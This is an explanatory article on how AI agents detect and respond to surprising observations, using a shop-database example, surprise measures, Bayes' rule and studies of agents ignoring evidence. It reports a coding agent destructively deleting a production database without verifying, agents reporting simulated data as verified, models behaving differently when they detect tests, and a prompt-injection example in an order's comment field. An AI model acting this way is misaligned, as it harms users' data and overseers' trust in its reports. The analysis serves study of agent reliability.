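# How AI agents should respond to a single surprising observation

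## What a surprising observation is and what an agent can do about it

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps by taking actions and reading their results. Most current agents run on a language model, a program that learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and use tools to search files, run commands and query databases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes in its definition that an agent's tasks involve uncertain outcomes along the way and that the agent works "with little to no human oversight". An agent will eventually read something that conflicts with its understanding of the situation, often when nobody is watching.

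A surprising observation, or anomaly, is one that was very improbable under the agent's current beliefs. Surprise is relative to the agent, so a new order in a shop's database is an anomaly to an agent that believes the database is no longer in use, but routine to one that knows it is live. An agent with vague enough beliefs can hardly be surprised. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Beware the Unsurprised* (2007) similarly warns that people who take startling data calmly may have had a model too vague for anything to contradict.

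### Where an agent's expectations come from

An agent never sees the full state of the system it works on, so it has to rely on its own, possibly mistaken, representation of that state. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) calls this representation a belief state, and the agent should revise it after each new result. "Belief" is meant modestly here, in line with *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026), which counts information as part of an agent's world model if the agent can use it to choose, verify or revise later actions.

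Some of that information comes from the instructions, some from what the agent has read since the task began, and the rest from training. A model that learns to predict text well also learns a lot about how the things described in the text behave. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) cites Othello-GPT, a language model that learned from sequences of moves in the board game Othello and formed internal representations of the game. Similarly, a model that has read many pages about databases has learned that test copies exist and that people forget about them. This knowledge may not be true of the database at hand. *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (2026) notes that an agent's predictions about the effects of its actions may contain invented details that do not match the actual environment.

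Very little of this picture exists as a statement that anyone could read. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, describe a language model at run time as a fixed function from the text so far to a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word):

p_θ(x_t | x_<t)

Here x_<t is the text so far, x_t is the next token and θ is the model's weights, which are set during training. A new observation adds to the text but doesn't change θ. The model's expectations consist of the low probability it would give to certain continuations, such as "Tokyo" after "The capital of France is now", an example from *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026). The model itself keeps no separate list of predictions about the database to check a tool's output against.

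*Learning Unknown Event Models* (Molineaux and Aha, 2014) describes an agent whose planner produced each plan together with the state it expected after every action. A controller compared each observation with the expected state, and any mismatch started a search for an explanation. A language-model agent has no such check unless someone builds one around it. Upreti and colleagues warn that current agents can paraphrase a contradictory tool result until it agrees with what came before, though they offer this as a general observation, not a measurement.

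Putting an expectation into words seems to help agents check it. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as deleting a folder, with the user adding "It is empty" when the folder's record showed one item. Among the 27 agents that reliably went ahead when the claim was true (in 95% of runs), 28% of runs still ended in action when the record showed the claim was false. When the researchers removed the sentence about emptiness and changed nothing else, the same agents acted in 67% of the runs with an item in the folder. Not all of that difference is neglect, since a user who never called the folder empty may well want it deleted along with its contents. Still, the agents treated the stated claim as something to check against the record. The newest models in the study, from Anthropic and OpenAI, never acted on a false claim.

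### An order in an unused database

Suppose an online shop keeps a live database of its orders and, on the same servers, a copy that its developers once used to test software. A developer tells an agent to delete the copy, saying nobody uses it any more. The deletion would be permanent. Before going ahead, the agent runs a routine check that returns the latest row in the copy's orders table, and the row's timestamp is two minutes old.

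Five kinds of explanation are open to the agent.

| Explanation | What happened | What it means for the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | A developer opened an old bookmark and placed a dummy order, as happens once or twice a year | The copy is unused in every sense that matters, and deleting it is fine |
| Faulty observation | The server's clock is wrong, or the agent's query went to the live database by mistake | The timestamp is no evidence that anyone uses the copy, but a misdirected query is a warning about where the delete command might go |
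| A change in the world | The live database failed this morning and the shop switched over to the copy | The instruction was right when the developer last checked, and is now badly wrong |
| A model that was wrong from the start | One branch of the shop has taken its orders through this database for months | The instruction was never right |
| Something planted or staged | An outsider wrote the row to steer the agent, or testers wrote it to see what the agent would do | The row reflects somebody's purpose, and the copy may or may not be in use |

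People who work with data learn to suspect error early. If a company's count of users doubles overnight, a logging bug is a more likely cause than real growth. An agent can also make the error itself. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for agents, describes an agent that intends to press a button labeled "a113" but issues a command for "113". So an agent that concludes a surprising observation is probably an error still has to decide whether to go on. A wrong clock is harmless here, but an agent that has been reading the wrong database may be about to delete the wrong one.

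A change in the world and a model that was wrong from the start look identical at the moment of surprise, but they have different implications for older evidence. If the shop switched over this morning, last month's signs of disuse were accurate but are now out of date. If a branch has been using the database all along, those signs were misleading and the agent should ask what else it got wrong. The search procedure in Molineaux and Aha's program distinguished the two cases. It could repair a contradiction by adding or removing an event, or by supposing that the initial conditions had been different. Each of these repairs added 1 point to an explanation's score, while supposing an event of an unknown kind added 10, and the search favoured the consistent explanation with the lowest score. The program therefore tended to try familiar explanations before concluding that its model of the world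 lacked something. However, it could not discard an observation, because it treated everything it observed as true. That was workable in small simulated worlds but would not be on a real server.

In a real case from April 2026, an agent's picture of its situation was wrong from the start. A coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses, along with its backups. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records an outage of 30 hours. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was working in a test environment when it hit a problem with a credential, and it tried to fix the problem by deleting some cloud storage that the live database depended on.

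Strangers can plant observations by writing text that agents read. An order form usually has a field for comments, and a stranger could use it to tell the agent to send the customer table somewhere before deleting anything. This is prompt injection, which means planting text in what an agent reads to make the agent act for someone other than its user. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) lists prompt injection and untrusted retrieved content among the growing security pressures on agents.

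Staged observations come from people testing the agent. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions to tasks inside the environments where agents were working, to see whether the agents would use them. An agent that suspects a test is therefore sometimes right. Some models can already distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. But if an agent guesses that the order is a test and deletes the database, it may destroy a real shop's records.

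### Four responses

The agent can *discount* the order, leaving its beliefs nearly unchanged because the observation is probably chance or error. It can *investigate* the cause, gathering more evidence before relying on any explanation, for instance by reading earlier rows or listing which programs have a connection open. It can *update* its beliefs on the evidence, so that it now thinks the copy may well be in use. Or it can *escalate* the matter to a person or system with the authority to decide it, in this case by writing to the developer.

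Each of these responses is wrong in some cases. Discounting the observation is a serious mistake if the shop switched over this morning. Investigating wastes effort when no available check could tell the explanations apart, and it may never end. Updating on a clock error gives the agent a false belief, and escalating every oddity leaves the developer doing the agent's work. Molineaux and Aha give the example of an underwater vehicle that encounters an oil plume it has no model of. By default, it might surface at once and report, which takes hours. If it first learned how the plume spreads, it might find the source.

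An agent can also combine these responses. Zhao and colleagues propose a standard for when an agent may act on a claim it has not verified, such as "the folder is empty". It may act if its observations show that the claim holds, if the user settled the question when the agent raised it, or if the agent tells the user about the doubt while the act can still be undone. The agent should therefore look when a read-only check can settle the claim, and ask when none can. Telling the developer afterwards doesn't help if a deletion is permanent, so with the shop's database the agent must look or ask first. The PocketOS agent did neither. In its later account, quoted in Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'*, it wrote that it "should have asked you first or found a non-destructive solution". A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of why it acted, but this one is a fair list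 of the steps the agent skipped.

### Changing a belief and changing an action

An agent's beliefs and its actions, such as pausing, asking or deleting, don't have to change together. Suppose that after seeing the order, the agent still thinks there is a 95% chance that the copy is unused. Even if that estimate is good, it is a poor reason to delete the copy straight away if checking the earlier rows takes a few seconds. The agent can stop and check while still thinking that the surprise is probably nothing.

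In *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, the philosopher Michael Bratman (1992) described something close to this in people. He argued that people act on what they accept in a particular context as well as on what they believe. Practical pressures can make it reasonable to take a proposition for granted in one setting and not in another. The agent can accept "this copy is unused" when summarizing what is on the server but not when deciding whether to run the delete command, even if the probability is the same in both cases.

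An agent can also have the right information and fail to use it. In another set of tasks, Zhao and colleagues asked agents to cancel a flight reservation under a certain name. The search displayed one matching reservation but gave the total as two. Most agents could report the number of matches when asked separately. Yet in at least a quarter of their runs, most of those agents acted on the displayed record without settling which one the user meant. Across all 36 earlier agents in the study, the cancellation or its equivalent went through in 54% of runs when the search displayed one record, compared with 20% when it listed both. The newest models opened the second record and never acted.

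### Why one observation is harder than many

When an agent has plenty of data, one wild value usually does little harm. Twenty thermometer readings of 20 °C and one of 80 °C average just under 23 °C, the median stays at 20 °C, and the agreement among the twenty shows how far the thermometer can be trusted. Ten orders spread over the past hour would make the forgotten bookmark very unlikely, though they would not rule out a clock that misdates every row. With a single order, the agent has no other data to compare it with. All five explanations fit, and the agent can only tell them apart using what it knew beforehand and what it can find out next.

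The agent also can't rely on a fixed habit, since both neglect and overreaction do damage. In one of the benchmarks that Engländer and colleagues used, 97.54% of gpt-oss-120b's runs showed it documentation for a command that would return the complete solution, but it called the command in only 0.53%. The agent mostly carried on as though it had read nothing unusual. Some of that may be a proper reluctance to cheat, which the experiment does not separate from inattention.

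In the study by Zhao and colleagues, a few agents overreacted, holding back even when exactly one record matched and nothing was wrong. Mistral Large 3 carried out only 8% of these clear instructions. The researchers also tested an addition to the agents' standing instructions that told them to ask whenever a description fitted several records or a record contradicted the user. When two records matched but one appeared only in a count, the addition reduced the rate at which agents acted from 54% to 9%. However, it made 16 of the 36 agents hold back generally, and they acted in at most a quarter of runs even when there was a single record and no reason to hesitate. Only seven agents became selective, going ahead with one record and mostly holding back with two.

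## How an agent can notice a surprise, and how often current agents do

To notice a surprise, an agent needs an expectation and a way to judge how far an observation departs from it. Statistics offers good tools for judging the departure, but getting agents to hold an expectation, and to act when that expectation fails, has been harder.

### Two measures of surprise

*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 proposed measures of surprise, two of which matter most here.

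Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what it observed:

surprisal(y) = −log₂ p(y)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. An observation with a probability of one half has 1 bit of surprisal, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has 10 bits.

Bayesian surprise measures how far the observation moves the agent's beliefs. Write p(h) for the probability of an explanation h beforehand and p(h | y) for its probability once the agent has seen y. Then

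Bayesian surprise(y) = Σ p(h | y) · log₂ [ p(h | y) / p(h) ]

where the sum runs over all the explanations. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities. It equals zero when the observation leaves the agent's beliefs as they were.

Surprisal and Bayesian surprise can differ, as the shop's database shows. Suppose the agent gives a 2% chance that the copy is in use. It expects a check to find a fresh order half the time if the copy is in use, and once in a thousand checks if it isn't, leaving aside clock errors and the other explanations for now. The probability of seeing a fresh order is then 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 1.1%, so the surprisal is 6.5 bits. Seeing the order raises the chance that the copy is in use from 2% to 91%, and the Bayesian surprise is 4.7 bits. Modirshanechi and colleagues put the two sets of beliefs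 in the opposite order, which gives 3.3 bits, but both versions are zero when the beliefs don't change.

The same row also contains an order ID, a random string of 32 characters drawn from 16 symbols. There are 2¹²⁸ such strings, so each has a surprisal of 128 bits. But the string is equally probable whether or not anyone uses the copy, so seeing it doesn't change the agent's beliefs, and the Bayesian surprise is zero. An agent that ranked observations by surprisal would investigate the ID instead of the timestamp.

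*Mutual Information Surprise* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with a dartboard. If darts land evenly across the board, every landing spot is very improbable, but someone who already knows that they land evenly learns nothing from seeing where one lands.

Bayesian surprise also has a weakness, because an overconfident agent barely changes its beliefs. If the agent had started with a one-in-a-million chance that the copy was in use, the fresh order would raise that to about 1 in 2,000. The surprisal would be about 10 bits, but the Bayesian surprise would be less than a hundredth of a bit. Wang, Zeng and colleagues give the example of the J particle, which lives unusually long for a particle of its class. Under standard updating, a single observation of it would barely have shifted physicists' beliefs about particle lifetimes. High surprisal with almost no Bayesian surprise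 can therefore mean either that the observation is noise or that the agent is too confident to learn from it. Other definitions try to compensate for this. Confidence-corrected surprise compares the agent's beliefs with those that an agent with no prior opinion would form from the same observation, and Bayes factor surprise measures how strongly the observation suggests that the world has changed.

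### Kinds of anomaly and where to set the alarm

Statisticians sort anomalies by how much data it takes to see them. A point anomaly is odd on its own, like an order with a negative price. A contextual anomaly is odd only in its setting, like the fresh order in the disused copy. A collective anomaly is a set of observations that is odd as a whole, even though each observation is ordinary.

Collective anomalies are easy to miss. *AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes one from an automated research system in which AI agents plan experiments, run them and audit the results. A trained robot policy never touched its target object in 1,280 episodes, yet every episode reported normal completion. One such episode might mean little, but 1,280 of them mean that the experiment failed, and the agents didn't notice. In other robot experiments, they treated videos of grippers closing on empty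 air as normal evidence. The developers recalled these cases from using their own system and don't report how often the agents did catch a problem.

Any detector needs a threshold. For numbers, the threshold is often set on the z-score, which is a reading's distance from the average in standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings usually spread). If readings follow a bell curve, a threshold of three standard deviations flags about 1 normal reading in 370, and a threshold of four flags about 1 in 16,000. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed problems, so the right setting depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

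The three-deviation rule fails when data are scarce, because an extreme reading inflates the standard deviation it is measured against. Among n readings, none can lie more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from their average. For ten readings that limit is 2.85, so the rule would not flag the tenth thermometer even if it showed 8,000 °C and the other nine showed 20 °C. It is safer to compare a new reading with the median, or with a spread calculated from earlier readings alone.

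### Why a model's token probabilities are a poor guide

Most of what an agent reads is text, which has no average or standard deviation. But a language model assigns a probability to every token, so it might seem that an agent could notice surprises by running each tool output through the model and flagging the improbable passages.

Token probabilities measure how surprising the wording is, which can differ from how surprising the fact is. A database tool can report the same fact as "1 row", as "count: 1" or as a small table, and the model must divide its probability among them. A harmless change in date format could therefore look more surprising than a live order in the usual format. Random strings also distort the measure, since the order ID's 128 bits would outweigh everything else in the row.

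Even the timestamp may not stand out, because its final digits are hard to predict whether the order came in two minutes ago or two years ago. It is alarming because it is so close to the current time, even though the developer said nobody uses the copy. The agent has to work that out, and the probabilities of the digits may not reflect it.

The probabilities that a model gives to its own words are not much better as a sign of trouble. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, recorded them for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, as it worked on scientific tasks. The average log-probability per token was −0.20 on tasks with a well-defined procedure and about −0.27 on harder ones, such as identifying an unknown molecule. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probabilities were about 82% and 76%. The model was less confident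 on the harder tasks, but the drop was small compared with the difference in results. In two of the harder domains, an agent had a less than 5% chance of succeeding on every one of four to six attempts.

To get a surprisal about the world, someone has to choose an event in the world, such as "the newest row is less than a day old", and give it a probability. Amayuelas and colleagues make this part of their standard for curiosity. They say a curious agent keeps a predictive model of whatever it is investigating, improves that model through interaction, and, in open-ended work, chooses for itself what to predict. They argue that current agents do none of this and only sample differently from a fixed distribution. That may be too harsh, because a model's predictions shift as new text enters its context, even if its output seldom includes them.

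### Why most alerts are false

Even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms when the events that matter are rare. Suppose a company's agents read 1,000,000 tool outputs a day, of which 10 matter. A detector that catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest would still raise about 1,000 false alarms a day.

| | Outputs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Matter | 10 | 9 |
| Don't matter | 999,990 | about 1,000 |
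| Total | 1,000,000 | about 1,009 |

Nine of the 1,009 alerts are real, or less than 1%. Half of the alerts would be real if the detector wrongly flagged only about 1 in 111,000 harmless outputs.

For a single agent, false alarms outnumber alerts that matter by just as much. If it reads 200 outputs during a task, it will meet a false alarm in roughly one task in five and something that matters in about one task in 500. An agent that dismissed every alert would be right more than 99% of the time, and a person who got a thousand such alerts a day would soon stop reading them.

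If a quick follow-up check clears 99% of the false alarms and keeps all nine real ones, about 19 alerts remain, and nearly half of them are real. For an agent, this check might be one extra read-only query.

Experiments on agents seldom have base rates like these. Researchers usually plant a surprise in every run, because they would otherwise wait a long time for one. These experiments can therefore measure how often agents miss something that matters, but they provide little evidence about how many false alarms the same agents would raise in ordinary work.

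### Agents that pass over the answer

In April 2026, Engländer and colleagues published the most direct test so far of whether agents respond to an unexpected find. They planted complete solutions in three existing benchmarks. For Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, they put the solution in a file called solution.sh in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld, where agents handle email, notes and calendars through simulated apps, the researchers added a command that, according to its help text, would return the full solution.

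Each agent had ten attempts at every task. The researchers counted a "discovery" when one of the agent's commands put the planted solution in the text it was reading, whether or not the agent noticed it. They counted an "interaction" when a command referred to the solution, for instance to open or run it. The table gives the range across three models: gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a fine-tuned version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning.

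| Benchmark | Runs with a discovery | Runs with an interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

The file's name made little difference. On SWE-Bench, gpt-oss-120b interacted with a file named SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md in 7% of runs, slightly less often than with one named SOLUTION.sh. Changing how randomly the model sampled its words also had almost no effect.

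The tools available to the agent mattered more. When gpt-oss-120b had a file editor as well as the command line, its interaction rate on SWE-Bench fell from 17% to 11% in one agent framework and from 16% to 8% in another, although it solved more tasks in both. The researchers guess that an agent with an editor goes straight to editing, whereas one with only a command line has to look around first.

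More reasoning also helped. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b interacted with the solution in 11% of runs at its lowest reasoning setting, 28% at the middle one and 37% at the highest. On SWE-Bench the rate rose from under 1% to 17%. On AppWorld it stayed near zero at every setting.

Instructions raised the rate on Terminal-Bench moderately, from 23% with a basic prompt to 29% with an instruction to explore the environment first and 37% with an instruction to investigate every file. The last prompt also gave the best results on the original benchmark without planted solutions, raising the share of tasks solved on a single attempt from 40% to 44.5%, so some extra attention to the surroundings seems worthwhile in ordinary work.

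### Were the agents declining to cheat?

If agents avoid a labelled solution because they consider copying it cheating, the low interaction rates are weak evidence of whether they notice surprises.

Engländer and colleagues also tested whether agents left the solution unused because they suspected a trap or because they preferred to do the work themselves. They had GLM-4.7 classify the runs that never used the solution, based on the reasoning that gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7 itself wrote in the three turns after each discovery. It found no case in which an agent rejected the solution as suspicious. Agents stated a preference for their own approach in at most 4.9% of these runs. The researchers checked 50 classifications by hand and found that the supporting quotations were correct.

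The judge's five categories did not include "declining to cheat". An agent that wrote "using this would be cheating" would probably have been classified as preferring its own approach, so open refusals on those grounds must have been rare. On SWE-Bench, more than 96% of the unused solutions went unmentioned, which looks much more like inattention than an objection to cheating. In one AppWorld run, the agent listed "solution" among the available apps, then looked up phone commands.

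The evidence is weaker for Terminal-Bench. In 50% of these runs gpt-oss-120b never mentioned the solution, but in another 45% it mentioned the solution and didn't act on it, so it had noticed the file in some sense. Training that discourages shortcuts could also teach a model to pass over a suspicious file without writing down why, and a judge that reads only the written reasoning would miss that.

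The researchers also ran gpt-oss-120b with an explicit instruction to execute the file, and interaction rose to 95%, which shows that the agent was able to use it. This doesn't settle the question of cheating, because the instruction gave the agent permission. The researchers also tried a gentler, more informative intervention that gave no explicit permission. When the solution first appeared, they inserted a message asking the agent whether anything it had observed might be relevant to the task, and interaction rose from 37% to 53%. Many of the earlier omissions were therefore probably lapses of attention, though an agent might still have taken the message as a hint.

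### Missing evidence of a mistake

An agent that passes over a free solution loses little, because it can still do the task. Seeing whether an agent responds to evidence that it is wrong is a better test of the skill it needs in the shop's database, and using such evidence is clearly not cheating.

In some *MIRAGE-Bench* tests, an action doesn't have its expected effect. In one, an agent has to tell several colleagues about problems with their passwords. It tries to switch from Mike Chen's chat to Mark Johnson's, but the click doesn't work and the screen still shows Mike's name. If the agent assumes the switch succeeded, it sends Mark's password details to Mike. The researchers saved such moments as text, gave the same text to each model and had a judge model grade its next action.

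On these unexpected transitions, models acted on false beliefs about what was on the screen in 21% to 56% of cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest rate, and two of Meta's Llama models tied for the highest. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. The tests were built around moments where agents had already gone wrong, so the rates measure how models handle known hazards and probably overstate how often agents err in ordinary use. The judge agreed with human graders on about three-quarters of a sample.

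An agent has more chances to catch a mistake in a longer run. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs from systems in which several agents work together on questions or programming tasks. For each run, they looked for the earliest error that led to the failure and for any earlier or later observation that contradicted it. Half of these errors occurred in roughly the first fifth of the run.

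In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained contradicting evidence before the failure became visible. Agents acted on that evidence in only 7 of the 68 runs and left it unused in 60 (88%). In 41 of those 60, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. In one of these 60 runs, a verifying agent noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

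An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 29 runs (31%), but no response fully removed the error. Usually the agents made a new plan that kept the mistaken belief, and the same problem came back in another form. Noticing a problem is therefore of limited use unless the agent also finds out which belief to give up.

The sample contains only failed runs, so the 88% can't be used to estimate how often agents ignore contrary evidence in general. Runs in which an agent noticed the contradiction and corrected itself would often have succeeded, which would have excluded them from the study. Agents may also ignore many warnings in successful runs without harm, and without data on those runs, nobody can tell whether ignoring warnings makes failure more likely.

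The annotator was also an AI model, Anthropic's Claude, and the researchers report no check of its agreement with human annotators using the same protocol. Every run was already known to have failed, which makes warnings easier to find in hindsight. As a partial check, the researchers compared the errors it chose with the steps that earlier human annotators had labelled as decisive. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of the 88 runs with such labels. The two labelling tasks differed slightly, so perfect agreement was unlikely.

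### Agents in the laboratory

Scientific work is a natural test of whether agents notice surprises, because an experiment is only useful if its result can change somebody's mind. Ríos-García and colleagues ran agents more than 25,000 times across eight scientific domains. In one, the agent had to identify the metal ions dissolved in a sample by adding reagents, heating the mixture and watching for colour changes. In another, it had to work out a hidden circuit from resistance measurements.

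The team then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label the steps in a sample of the transcripts, marking where the agent formed a hypothesis, tested it, gathered evidence or updated a belief. In 68% of the transcripts, the agent obtained a result and went on without using it. In 71% it never updated a belief, and in 26% it revised a belief because evidence refuted it. These automatic labels have better support than those in the study of failed runs, because on 25 transcripts they agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

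The percentages are shares of transcripts. According to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, the team annotated 619 tasks, and the agent ignored evidence at least once in 68% of them. A long and otherwise careful run would count if the agent left one result unused. The 26% is also a share of all transcripts, which may include runs where nothing refuted the agent's belief, so it doesn't measure how often agents accepted a refutation.

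Agents left evidence unused in 82% of transcripts on tasks with a set procedure, where many outputs are routine and ignoring one may do no harm. On tasks that depended on forming and testing hypotheses, where evidence matters more, the rate fell to 60%, which is still far higher than one would want from a chemist.

The newest of the three models in that study came out in September 2025. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tested more recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6. Zhang and Li altered the data behind each of 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells. In one version they removed the evidence for the correct answer, and in another they edited the data to support a different answer.

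The Claude agents scored 95% with the original data and 83% with no data, so they could answer most of the questions from prior knowledge. When the researchers removed the evidence, the agents stated in only 35% of runs that the data could not settle the question, and in most of those runs they still gave the original answer. One agent noticed that the gene PECAM1 was missing from the data but chose it anyway as "the only option left". The multiple-choice format accounts for some of this behavior. When the researchers added an option for insufficient data, the credit for the original answer fell by more than half.

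When the data pointed to a different answer, the Claude agents followed the data in 61% of runs, and the two GPT-5.6 models did so about as often. Most of the runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict, and agents followed reversals that looked biologically ordinary in only 67% of runs. Both findings make it less likely that the agents were sensibly discounting suspicious data, as a biologist might after seeing a famous marker gene in the wrong kind of cell and suspecting a mislabelled file.

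Prior knowledge seems to explain much of the resistance. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in ten questions with meaningless codes, the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could analyse the data well when they had no remembered answer that conflicted with it.

Each agent also had to state whether the data supported its choice, and these self-reports were more sensitive to reversals than the answers were. Agents claimed full support in only 13% of the runs where they kept the original answer after a reversal, compared with 84% of the runs where they followed the data. So the newest agents in these studies often notice that something doesn't fit, but answer as if it did. The newest models did better on the simpler folder and reservation tasks from Zhao and colleagues.

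### Writing the expectation down

A practical remedy is to have the agent write down what it expects before each action and compare the result afterwards. Before querying the copy of the shop's database, it might write, "The newest order should be at least a month old." The fresh order then contradicts the agent's written prediction. This also avoids the problem with token probabilities, because the prediction is about orders, not about how the tool words its output.

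There is little direct evidence that this works. In the folder experiment by Zhao and colleagues, agents were more careful once the user had said the folder was empty, which is encouraging, but the expectation came from the user, not the agent. Engländer and colleagues ran a closer test, in which one prompt told gpt-oss-120b to pause after each command and compare the output with its expected result. On Terminal-Bench the interaction rate was 30.6%, against 29.3% with the exploration prompt alone. However, the prompt asked for the comparison after the result was in, and an agent that hasn't committed to a prediction beforehand can easily decide that the result is roughly what it expected.

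Some research systems do require an agent to commit in advance. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a protocol in which an agent records how strongly it believes a hypothesis, tests it, and then ties any change in that belief to specific evidence. Agents that only made plans tested hypotheses, gathered evidence, and moved on to more hypotheses or tests without ever recording a revised belief. Agents using the protocol revised their beliefs in both directions and on every task. *EvoSCM* (2026) uses a causal model, a map of what affects what, to link an agent's hypotheses to predictions and experimental results. Such records make it much easier for a person to see when and why an agent changed its mind, but they don't by themselves establish that it did so at the right times.

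Prompts and surrounding software may not help much. In a statistical analysis, Ríos-García and colleagues attributed 41.4% of the explained variation in success to the model's reasoning ability and only 1.5% to the scaffold, the software that runs the model in a loop and passes it tool results. They concluded that better scaffolds alone won't fix the neglect of evidence. But they compared only two common scaffolds, and neither forced the agent to commit to a prediction, so that remedy remains largely untested.

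A prediction has to be specific enough to fail if it is to be useful. Almost any result would satisfy "The query will return some rows." Many results would contradict "The newest order is at least a month old," and an ordinary program could check it without relying on the model's judgement. If the check failed, the program could prompt the agent to stop and think. In the experiment with planted solutions, a well-timed reminder helped, but the researchers could time it only because they knew what they had planted. In real work, a failed prediction could show when a reminder is needed. This would still cover only what the agent had thought to predict, so an agent that wrote down the expected age of the newest order could overlook a strange instruction in the comments field of the same row.

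## How much one observation should change a belief

An agent that notices a surprise can use Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on evidence, to decide how much to change its beliefs. To apply the rule, the agent compares explanations with each other.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

For two explanations A and B and an observation y, the rule is

p(A | y) / p(B | y) = [ p(A) / p(B) ] × [ p(y | A) / p(y | B) ]

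The left side is the odds of A against B once the agent has seen y. On the right, the first ratio is the odds beforehand, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable y is under A than under B. For the fresh order in the shop's database, odds of 1 to 49 and a likelihood ratio of 500 give about 10 to 1, the same 91% as before.

A surprising observation should change a belief only when a rival explanation predicts it better. A low probability under the current belief is not enough. If the current belief and every rival gave the observation a one-in-a-million chance, the odds between them stay the same, as they did with the random order ID. Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner (2016), in *Balancing New Against Old Information*, imagine a company car park where a little red car stands in the same space every morning. A green BMW there would be a surprise, and a visitor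 or a colleague's new car would explain it much better than the belief that nothing has changed.

### A thermometer that reads 30

Suppose an agent believes a room is at 20 °C, with a standard deviation of 1 degree. Its sensor's errors also have a standard deviation of 1 degree. The sensor now reads 30 °C.

If the belief and the errors both follow normal distributions (bell curves), Bayes' rule reduces to a weighted average:

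new estimate = old estimate + K × (reading − old estimate)

K = (belief's s.d.)² / [ (belief's s.d.)² + (sensor's s.d.)² ]

Here K is one half, so the estimate moves to 25. K is smaller when more evidence supports the belief. If the belief's standard deviation were 0.1, the same reading would move the estimate only to 20.1.

The same observation should therefore sometimes change two equal estimates by different amounts. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) illustrates this with coin tosses. An observer who starts with no view about a coin and sees k heads in n tosses should put the chance of heads at (k + 1)/(n + 2). That is one half after 1 head in 2 tosses, and also after 500 heads in 1,000. One more head should raise the estimate to 0.6 in the first case and to 0.5005 in the second.

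The estimate of 25 is odd, though. It requires the room to be five standard deviations warmer than the agent believed and the sensor to be wrong by another five. Under the agent's assumptions, the chance of a reading of 30 or more was less than one in a trillion. The formula moves the estimate halfway to the reading however unlikely the reading is, whether it is 21 or 90. The agent has considered no other explanation, so it can't assign probability to one.

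The example also includes two more explanations for a reading. There is a 1% chance that it is a glitch, a number unrelated to the temperature, and a 0.1% chance that the temperature has really jumped since the last reading. In both cases, every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely.

| Explanation | Chance beforehand | Probability of a reading near 30, per degree | Product | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
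| Ordinary error | 98.9% | 0.000000000004 | 0.000000000004 | almost 0 |
| Glitch | 1% | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 91% |
| Real jump | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 9% |

A glitch is now 10 times as likely as a real jump. The room is still at about 20 degrees if the reading was a glitch, and at about 30 if the jump was real. The average weighted by these probabilities is 20.9 degrees, but the agent considers that temperature very unlikely because its belief has one peak near 20 and a much smaller one near 30. If the agent has to protect something that spoils at 28 degrees, the 9% chance of a real jump matters more than the average.

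The 10 to 1 odds of a glitch come entirely from how much more common glitches are than real jumps. A reading of 30 is equally likely under both explanations, and so is a reading of 70. The agent can therefore infer from the size of the surprise that something unusual happened, but not whether it was a glitch or a real jump. To do better, the agent has to know how real jumps differ from glitches. If real jumps always leave this room between 10 and 40 degrees, a reading of 30 is about three times as likely after a real jump as after a glitch, and the odds of a glitch drop to 3 to 1. A reading of 70 would then almost certainly be a glitch.

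An explanation that fits an observation perfectly can still be less likely than one that fits it poorly. Suppose a prankster set the sensor to show 30. That would guarantee the reading, whereas a glitch lands within half a degree of 30 only 1% of the time. But if the chance of such a prank is one in a million, a glitch is still 100 times more likely. People can invent a perfectly fitting explanation for any observation after the fact, so an explanation's low probability beforehand has to count against it.

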